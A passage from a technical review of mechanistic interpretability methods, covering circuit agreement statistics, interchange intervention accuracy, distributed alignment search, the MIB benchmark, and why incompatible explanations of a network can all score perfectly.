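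The median edge overlap was 4%, about the same as for Chen and colleagues' pair. The circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015. Calculated from those two figures, the agreement expected by chance is 59.7%. Mahale presents this near-chance agreement as an answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, arguing that interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same prompts.

### Whether the two studies conflict

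Many of Mahale's circuits are poor explanations of the behaviour. A third of them (2,492) have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits choose correctly between two names about 51% of the time, compared with more than 99% for GPT-2 small. If two such circuits fail on different prompts, that is weak evidence about how the model works.

Setting those circuits aside doesn't raise kappa much, however. It stays between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size. Where accuracy reaches 95%, the circuits agree on 92% of prompts, but 90.5% agreement is expected by chance.

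*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that, in models above 70M parameters, its circuits agree on 78% to 93% of prompts, and cites this as evidence that they function alike. But circuits with the same average accuracies would agree on 79% to 93% of prompts by chance. The reported kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. If a low kappa ruled out a shared mechanism, it would do so even for circuits that transfer almost perfectly.

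Surprisingly, circuits from the same band agree less, probably because same-band pairs come from different draws, each with its own prompts. If the researchers scored each circuit on its own draw, they were comparing verdicts on unrelated prompts, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. Mahale's figure could have the same problem, because the random seed selects the prompts and about four in five pairs have different seeds. If those pairs averaged a kappa of zero, the others would average roughly 0.07, which is still low.

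Even on identical prompts, kappa depends on how the ablation works. The table applies it to explanations A and B in the two-path example.

| Replacement for the ablated path | Accuracy of each | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | undefined |
| Random value, same for both circuits | 75% | 100% | 62.5% | 1 |
| Random value, drawn separately | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 0.33 |

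With separate draws, comparing A with itself also gives 0.33. The errors come from the random values inserted into the ablated path, so two runs of the same circuit fail on partly different inputs. A similar effect could lower kappa between accurate IOI circuits, because the full model makes very few errors, so most of a circuit's failures must come from what the ablation removed or inserted.

The two studies' results can both be correct. Transfer measures how much accuracy a circuit retains on other inputs, while kappa measures whether the remaining errors coincide. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* holds the method fixed and varies the words, while Mahale varies the method. Circuits could easily pass the transfer test and still have a kappa near zero. But Mahale's result does mean that circuits found with different defensible settings can't be treated as interchangeable on individual prompts.

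High transfer also doesn't establish that there is only one mechanism. In the two-path example, A and B share no edges and, under zero ablation, each works on every input. A transfer test would correctly show that they are interchangeable, but the network still has two paths. The paper reporting the Pythia experiments acknowledges this limit, noting that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show whether the model has independent pathways.

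A decisive experiment would take circuits from many settings, as Mahale did, and keep only those accurate under one common ablation. It would match the circuits for size and run them on the same prompts with the same replacement values, leaving only each circuit's own edges intact. Running each circuit again with fresh replacement values and computing kappa between its two runs would give a ceiling for comparisons made with separate draws. For a pair of circuits, A and B, the experiment would then remove the edges found only in A from the full model, then those found only in B, then both sets together.

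| If the model has | Transfer | Kappa between circuits | Removing the edges that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, imprecisely located | High | Near the ceiling | Little damage, even when both sets go |
| Two redundant mechanisms | High | Possibly near the ceiling | Little damage from either set, severe damage from both |
| Separate mechanisms for different inputs | Low | Low | Each set damages different inputs |

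Only removing both circuits together can distinguish one mechanism from two redundant ones. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered but not yet run a smaller version of the settings sweep on Pythia-160m. With that run, both approaches would have been applied to the same model, though still on different tasks. The registered design repeats the existing measures and does not include a joint removal.

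## Accuracy under interchange interventions

Causal abstraction compares a network with the algorithm it is claimed to run. Overlap, edit distance and ablation profiles don't involve the algorithm, so they can't settle a dispute about which one a circuit runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a simple algorithm as a faithful simplification of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network.

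### From an algorithm to a score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate the test with two-digit addition:

1. Write the proposed algorithm with named variables. Here, Carry is 1 if the units digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm adds it to the tens digits.
2. Choose an alignment map, which says which activations in the network stand for Carry.
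3. Intervene on the algorithm. With 17 + 25 as the base input, Carry is 1. With 30 + 47 as the source input, it is 0. Running the algorithm on the base with Carry set to its source value gives 32 instead of 42.
4. Do the same to the network by activation patching, copying the aligned activations from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25.
5. Compare the outputs. The intervention succeeds if the network also answers 32.

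Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over a set D of base–source pairs:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; Π ← s) = H(b; V ← s)].

N(b; Π ← s) is the network's output on base b when the aligned activations Π are set to their values on source s. H(b; V ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when its variable V is set to its value on s. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

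Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the formula uses only the algorithm's output. Two different algorithms therefore get the same score if they predict the same outputs for the swaps in D.

In the two-path example, the network outputs max(P, Q). The proposed algorithm stores x in V and outputs V, so after a swap it always predicts the source value. The table shows what the network does when V is aligned with P, with Q, or with both.

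| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | Swap P | Swap Q | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IIA | | | 75% | 75% | 100% |

The single-node alignments fail only when the base is 1 and the source is 0, because the untouched node still holds a 1 and keeps the output at 1. Explanations A (through P) and B (through Q) name different locations, but they get the same score and fail on the same pair. Both wrongly leave out a path. Their score of 75% is only 25 points above the 50% that swapping nothing would score.

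### Directions in activation space

So far, the alignment map has assigned a variable to whole nodes. But a network can spread one variable over many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can make a correct algorithm look wrong. Their example network computes p AND q with two hidden neurons,

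h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The obvious algorithm stores p in V₁ and q in V₂, then outputs V₁ AND V₂. Suppose we align V₁ with h₁ and take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. The algorithm predicts "true", but the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers "false".

The neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate the pair (h₁, h₂) back before swapping, the two coordinates are exactly p and q, and every swap succeeds. (Even with the wrong alignment, only one of the 16 base–source pairs fails for V₁, an IIA of 94%. Swapping nothing would score 75%.)

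Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. It replaces the base activations h_b with

h_b + R Rᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source activations and R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. This copies the source's position along those k directions and leaves everything else alone. Gradient descent adjusts R until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible, while the network stays fixed.

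DAS reached 100% IIA in both of Geiger and colleagues' experiments. In one, a small network judged whether (w = x) = (y = z). In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, and the proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". The aligned directions in the language model were made up of separate representations of the two words. The explanation that the model stores the relation between the words could therefore score 100% even if the model stored only the words themselves.

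In the two-path example, the activations (P, Q) are always (0, 0) or (1, 1). Swapping along the diagonal between these points changes both nodes together, so DAS can score 100% with a single direction. But training can also choose a direction that exaggerates the effect. Suppose we train only on pairs with base 0 and source 1, and reward a larger output. The best direction is 22.5 degrees from the P axis, and it sets P to 1.21 and Q to 0.5. The output is 1.21, whereas copying both nodes in full gives 1.

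Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report the same kind of excess in language models. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for copying all the activations at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects and so favours such parts. Training it instead to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess just before the output, across 14 models.

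IIA can hide this problem because it counts only whether the answer changes, not by how much. The excess can also mislead researchers about location. DAS sometimes found an effect at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect, so two researchers who used it might name different places that the network doesn't use. Copying the whole state at each place is an easy check, though redundancy can make it fail, as it does with single ablations. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly allow for redundancy by also measuring what each place adds when they swap it together with another region of the same layer.

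### From accuracy to agreement

IIA compares one explanation with a network, so equal scores, or even identical lists of successful pairs, don't show that two explanations agree with each other. A and B both score 75% and succeed on the same pairs. They look the same because they are tested differently, with P swapped in the test of A and Q swapped in the test of B.

The solution is to use both explanations to predict the results of the same interventions, including swaps of parts that play no role in one of them. If A is right that the network uses only P, swapping Q should leave the output at its base value. Three possible swaps (P, Q or both) and four base–source pairs give 12 interventions, and A and B predict different outputs for four of them.

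| Swapped | Base | Source | A predicts | B predicts | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Explanations A and B are each right on 10 of the 12 interventions, but they disagree with each other on 4. An algorithm with two variables, V₁ and V₂, one stored in P and the other in Q, that outputs V₁ OR V₂ would be right on all 12.

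When two explanations make different predictions, at most one can be right. The share of interventions on which they disagree, d, therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates:

d ≤ (1 − IIA_A) + (1 − IIA_B).

Here we extend IIA to count correct predictions over the whole common set. In the example, the disagreement d is 4/12, the largest possible when each explanation has an error rate of 2/12. Two explanations that both score 95% on a common set can disagree on at most 10% of it. This limit doesn't apply when researchers each report a score on their own interventions, as they usually do.

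Counting disagreements records only whether the answer flips, not how far the output moves. A graded version could use the "effect signatures" from *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026). For each variable in the algorithm and each candidate site in the network, the signature lists how far each swap moves the output over a fixed set of pairs. *PLOT* then matches variables to sites with similar signatures. The distance between two sites' signatures would show how differently the sites behave, but not whether they are the same site, since P and Q have identical signatures.

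### Which interventions to run

The choice of base–source pairs can produce almost any score. These are the results for the one-variable algorithm in the two-path example:

| Pairs tested | Swap nothing | Swap P or Q alone | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Base and source equal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Base and source different | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Base 0, source 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
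| Base 1, source 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Input pairs that give the variable the same value don't test whether the alignment carries it. They are still useful for checking that a swap doesn't disturb anything else, but it makes sense to report accuracy on them separately.

To compare two explanations, we also need pairs on which they predict different outputs. In MIB's multiple-choice task, one candidate variable is the position of the right option and another is the letter that labels it. Suppose the right option is fourth in the base and second in the source. If both prompts label the options A to D, swapping either variable should make the model answer B. If the source labels its options K, L, M and N instead, swapping the position should still give B, but swapping the letter should give L. Mueller and colleagues include pairs whose labels differ for this reason.

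Most tests also leave out the model's mistakes. MIB discards every example on which the model answers the base or source incorrectly, and this can hide large differences. Muratore and Mathis trained two sets of directions for the position variable on school science questions in Gemma-2-2B. They trained the first on the correct answers and the second on the model's own probabilities, which included its errors. The two sets had similar MIB scores, 71.5% and 70.0%. But when the source was a question the model got wrong, a swap along the first set transferred the model's answer 72.1% of the time, against 85.9% for the second. The second set is therefore the better choice for explaining what the model does, including when it is wrong, despite its slightly lower MIB score.

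### Algorithms that hold for some of the inputs

An IIA of 70% might mean that an algorithm is roughly right on every input, or that it is exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. In the second case, two researchers who propose different algorithms could both be right about different inputs.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers, each from 1 to 10. They tested three algorithms that first add two of the numbers (one for each possible pair), algorithms that store one number before any addition, and one that computes the total in one step. The one-step algorithm scored 100% at every layer, but it is trivial because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. In the middle layers, all the others were only partly accurate.

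Their solution is to assign different algorithms to different inputs. They test swaps in both directions between every two inputs, then look for the largest group of inputs within which one algorithm reaches a chosen IIA. They assign that algorithm to the group and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no other algorithm are assigned the trivial one. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs assigned a nontrivial algorithm.

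On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, one combination covered 88% of inputs at 100% IIA, while each algorithm in it covered less than half. At an IIA threshold of 80%, every algorithm already covered all the inputs, so combining them could not increase coverage.

The extra coverage is partly guaranteed, because the procedure starts with the largest group it can find for any one algorithm and can only add to it. It also chooses and scores the groups on the same inputs, and it doesn't count swaps between inputs in different groups.

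In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address the second of these problems by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In one test, Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test in both directions, but the hypothesis worked well for statements near the start or end of the list. IIA was 90% on new inputs that a classifier selected by position alone, and 98% on those selected by the model's learned features.

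But a high IIA within a group may mean very little. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to find directions for the language spoken in a city in Llama-3.1-8B. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within groups made up almost entirely of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. If both cities have the same language, the swap shouldn't change the answer, so making no swap would score just as well. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure of the directions.

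The same approach can help decide between algorithms that always give the same answers. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (a AND b) OR c, which is logically equivalent to (a OR c) AND (b OR c). Testing the final output as the variable at an early location in the network gave an IIA of about 0.78. The pattern of successes and failures separated inputs where a AND b was true from those where it was false. A further search then found an almost perfect match for a AND b at a later location. This supports the first algorithm, which computes a AND b as an intermediate step, over the second, which does not.

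### How certain the score is

An IIA measured on a few hundred interventions is only an estimate, and researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when they seem good enough. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides guarantees that allow for this. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, which makes the true score a well-defined average. If the sample size is fixed in advance, a standard bound gives the number of interventions needed to estimate the score within ±ε with confidence 1 − δ:

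n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

738 interventions are enough to estimate the score to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Asiaee also uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks them. The more efficient kind can be understood by picturing a gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score. At 95% confidence, the interval excludes a value once the bets against it have multiplied the gambler's money by 20.

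An agreement score applies only to the swap probability used to measure it. Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, including one that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, this version matched the original network 99% of the time. Certifying a score above 90% took 64 interventions, compared with 1,141 using the simpler kind of sequence. At a 50% chance of swapping, the match fell to 69%, and none of the simplified networks could be certified at 90%.

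To compare two explanations, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same interventions and tracking the difference in their scores, which usually varies less than the scores do. This shows which explanation is more accurate but not how often they agree. For example, A and B have an average difference of zero over the 12 interventions, although their predictions differ on four. To measure agreement, we can record 1 whenever the predictions differ and 0 otherwise, and the same guarantees apply to the average of these values. These intervals cannot show that IIA is the right measure, as Asiaee acknowledges, and even a true score of 100% can be compatible with several explanations.

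### The MIB benchmark

MIB provides fixed tasks, models and base–source pairs for comparing methods that locate variables. In the original results, DAS did best overall, while features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split activations into mostly inactive units) were no better than ordinary neurons. A 2025 competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), added two nonlinear extensions of DAS, both from one team. The newest scores, from November 2026, are for Muratore and Mathis's method, PSI, which needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them, not an executable algorithm.

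The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | Random directions | DAS | Best 2025 entry | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of answer, simple questions | 33 (33) | 77 (91) | 81 (94) | 80 (91) |
| Letter of answer, simple questions | 16 (31) | 94 (100) | 95 (100) | 98 (100) |
| Position of answer, science questions | 33 (33) | 74 (84) | no entry | 80 (92) |
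| Carry in addition | 26 (26) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Continent of a city | not reported | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | below DAS |

PSI had more training data and more updates than the published DAS, so its lead on the science questions doesn't show that it is a better method. When the two methods had equal data and updates on the simple questions, they performed about equally well. Small gaps on those questions could also be due to chance. In Muratore and Mathis's test of the position variable, each pair changes the score by 0.8 percentage points, which implies about 125 pairs and a margin of error of roughly five points for a score near 92%.

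The 2025 entries made their clearest gains on facts about cities. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The simpler of the two extensions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues say more controls are needed.

Scores for the carry variable are low, given that swapping nothing would score about 25%, because the swap should always change the answer in half of MIB's addition pairs and about half the time in the rest. Random directions score 26%, and in Gemma-2-2B, DAS averages only 31%. A low score could mean that the methods failed to find the variable or that the model doesn't add by carrying. In Llama, three methods reached almost the same best score, 64% or 65%, which suggests that the model doesn't add by carrying, but the methods are closely related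 and could all have missed the variable for the same reason.

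## Why incompatible explanations can all score perfectly

A high score on the carry variable would not have settled how Llama adds, because several incompatible explanations can reach 100% on the same network. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability. A method of explanation is non-identifiable if two incompatible explanations can both meet its standards of validity. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

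### Counting every explanation of a small network

To find out how many explanations can pass, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search exhaustively.

| Search | What they enumerated | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Every subgraph, run as a network of its own | Correct on all the XOR test data | 85 |
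| Interpretations | Every way to label a perfect circuit's neurons with logic gates | Labels consistent with the activations | 535.8 per circuit, on average |
| Algorithms | Formulas built from AND, OR and NOT, up to three levels deep | Equivalent to XOR | 56 |
| Mappings | Every assignment of two algorithms' gates to groups of neurons | IIA of 100% | 159 in total |

Running a subgraph on its own is equivalent to zero-ablating everything else. The network has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 possible sets of connections. In the two-path example, the same search would return three circuits (A, B and the one with both paths) if we ignore connections that lead nowhere.

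There are many interpretations because a neuron's activation can take more than two values, so there may be several places to put the cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. The search carries both labels into the next layer and drops one only if some later neuron can't be described as a gate acting on the labels already chosen. It doesn't count a swap of 0 and 1 as a new interpretation, and it ignores gates spread over several neurons.

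To find mappings, Méloux and colleagues picked two of the possible algorithms by hand and looked for groups of neurons that could represent their intermediate gates. They counted only "minimal" mappings, which no other perfect mapping extends, and found some for both algorithms. Altogether, the network had 45,543 circuit interpretations and 159 mappings, most of them incompatible with each other.

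However, these tests are easy to pass. XOR without noise has only four possible inputs, and so only 16 base–source pairs. A perfect IIA therefore rules out much less than it would on a task with thousands of distinct inputs.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

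Training the network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer on up to six logic gates at once. Both numbers fell as the number of gates increased to four, then showed no clear change up to six. Presumably a network that does more tasks has less spare capacity for redundant routes. A language model is far wider than these networks and also does far more tasks, so it's hard to say which effect would be stronger.

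In their largest test, Méloux and colleagues used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. But the part they searched was about as small as the XOR network, so the test mainly shows that the problem also occurs with more realistic data, not that it occurs in larger networks. For language models, the best direct evidence is still the pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap.

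### Any algorithm fits if the map is unrestricted

The XOR search assigned gates to neurons as they stood. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow the alignment map to be any reversible function of a layer's activations. An interchange intervention then converts the activations to new coordinates, replaces some of these with their values from the source input, and converts the result back. Sutter and colleagues prove that some map of this kind gives any algorithm for the task a perfect IIA on any network, under five assumptions:

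1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
5. The network solves the task.

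The first four are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers before training, if we ignore rounding.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. By the second assumption, a layer's activations always identify the input. Because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers, we can choose new coordinates so that each coordinate on its own has a different value for every input. Each coordinate then works as a serial number from which we can look up the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, one coordinate carries the source's serial number and the rest carry the base's. This combination never occurs in normal operation, so we can choose which activations it converts back to. We work out the algorithm's answer for the combination and choose unused activations that make the network give that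 answer. Unused activations are always available because uncountably many settings produce each answer.

In other words, the map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. We can build a small one for the two-path example, where the network computes P OR Q. Suppose somebody claims that it computes P AND Q. On normal inputs P and Q are equal, so the two algorithms give the same output. With the ordinary alignment, swapping P alone exposes the false claim, but it passes if we use new coordinates u and w:

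| New coordinates (u, w) | Activations (P, Q) | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 |

The network reaches the states in the first two rows by itself. The other two arise only after a swap, and we mapped them to activations that output 0, as AND requires. The AND algorithm now scores 100%, and so does the OR algorithm with the ordinary alignment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states the general result that, under minimal conditions and with no limit on the translation, every neural network implements every algorithm.

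The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks as maps. On the task of judging whether (w = x) = (y = z), linear maps had given a much lower IIA in a small network's third layer than in earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network stored the two equalities. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated a location. Even in networks with random weights, IIA exceeded 80%. For one algorithm, which stores the first input, IIA stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small.

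An experiment on the indirect object identification (IOI) task tested an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the maps must have supplied the answers. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

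But the maps failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. They had apparently memorised how to handle particular names. Testing on new names and running the same search on a random network are therefore useful checks on any claimed alignment.

### What justifies linear maps

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. In the two-path example, this rules out AND. With a linear map, the two states created by swapping u (base 0 with source 1, and base 1 with source 0) must add up to (1, 1). For AND to pass, both states must output 0, so neither can contain a positive number, which means their sum can't be (1, 1).

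The usual justification for a linear search is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. But Sutter and colleagues cite work that found exceptions, with the days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear search could miss variables stored like this. It also can't provide independent evidence for the hypothesis, because it assumes the hypothesis is true.

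Sutter and colleagues' own results give some support to linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of a linear map roughly followed the model's progress on IOI during training, while the largest nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start. They say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

A more modest argument for linear maps is that they have little capacity to store a lookup table. This argument doesn't depend on how networks encode information, but it makes linearity just one of several ways to limit a map's flexibility. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

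### The dispute over dormant pathways

Even linear maps can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. Swapping one coordinate of a linear map changes the base activations h_b to

h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] c,

where h_s is the source activations, r is the direction from which the map reads the difference, and c is the direction in which it writes the result. The two must satisfy r · c = 1. For the rotations in DAS, r and c are the same direction. A swap can change the answer if inputs differ along r and the output responds to changes along c, even if the network itself never passes information from one to the other.

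Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that turns an input x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The signal goes through h₃. The activation h₁ also holds x but is disconnected from the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is dormant (0 on every input). Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, and we patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had patched h₃. The patch changes h₂ from 0 to 2 because h₁ differs between the base and the source.

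Makelov and colleagues found what looks like a real case in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role in IOI for the MLP block in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Makelov's team used DAS to find a direction in this block that seemed to carry the positions of the names, and another in the running total at the same layer. They then removed each direction's null-space part, which the weights that read the activations map to zero. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference (at 100%, the two names tie on average) and the share of answers that flipped.

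| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part that the network does not use eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect but almost none of the running-total direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that only the running-total direction faithfully represents the names' positions.

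Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the null-space test would also reject good explanations. In the toy network, even h₃ has a null-space part. Without that part, a patch along h₃ gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect. They argue that differences between inputs will usually lie partly in directions that later weights ignore, so this overlap is ordinary geometry and not an illusion.

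But the 20% figure depends on whether we rescale the direction after removing its null-space part. The removal shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened version. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. The suspect direction also keeps all of its effect with rescaling, and 40% without. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in the toy network, with or without rescaling, because all of the network's directions have the same remainder once the null-space part is gone. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP blocks have hundreds of dimensions outside the null space.

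Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components usually share a signal. If three components each shifted the logit difference by almost half, they would flip the answer together, though none would do so alone.

The first row of the table seems to me stronger evidence than the null-space test. Copying the entire MLP block from the source input doesn't move the answer towards the source, so the block as a whole does not pass on the position signal. It could still contain two parts that both carry the signal and cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues note is another way to describe the same mathematics. They find this implausible because similar directions should exist in practically every MLP block between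 two parts that communicate. The running-total direction doesn't entirely pass this check either, since its effect is larger than that of the whole running total. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most such excesses to training objectives that reward larger effects.

Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is ultimately about what an explanation is for. Intervening on the MLP direction does change the output, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. But the direction is a poor guide to how the model produces a name when nobody intervenes.

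*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can arise even without a disconnected or dormant direction, when the network uses both directions for unrelated purposes. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can make a false algorithm pass every interchange intervention if inputs form well-separated clusters along one direction and the output responds reliably to another. The theorem also holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

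To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that no competent model follows: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. In Pythia-1B, they found a linear map under which swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model between "is" and "are". The map was a rotation plus one extra linear step on two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

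The same kind of map gave high scores for the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, where rotations had failed. But removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but this is fairly good evidence that Llama doesn't need those dimensions to add. The geometry was also suspicious, because the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions can line up for a genuine variable, such as subject-verb agreement.

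### Comparing families of implementations

If several explanations fit one network, it may help to ask which other networks each would fit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In the two-path example, if explanations A and B name the nodes, they are not equivalent, because a network in which Q always outputs 0 implements A but not B. They are the same interpretation if each specifies only that some node copies x to the output.

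Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They start with two networks and create variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. They then check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, where "closer" means that a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other more accurately. They repeat the comparison starting from the second network. If s is the number of times that a network is at least as close to its own variant, over n rounds of two comparisons, the networks' congruity is

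1 − |s/n − 1|.

When two networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

The test used networks that judge whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. It covered six algorithms for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks built for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

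On IOI, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This matches earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The match is weaker evidence than the permutation test, because Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which parts lay outside the circuit. Models in one family also share training data, which might make their activations similar on any task. A useful control would be a task that the two families are known to solve the same way.

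Congruity doesn't remove non-identifiability, because creating the variants requires a circuit, and if several circuits fit the network, the researcher has to pick one. After picking one, the researcher can use congruity to show that two networks work alike without naming the algorithm.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Some explanations tie only because researchers haven't run the right experiment, or enough of it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, work out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. Their central quantity is the information distance from the true mechanism θ to the nearest mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false:

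D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_a(θ) ‖ P_a(θ′)).

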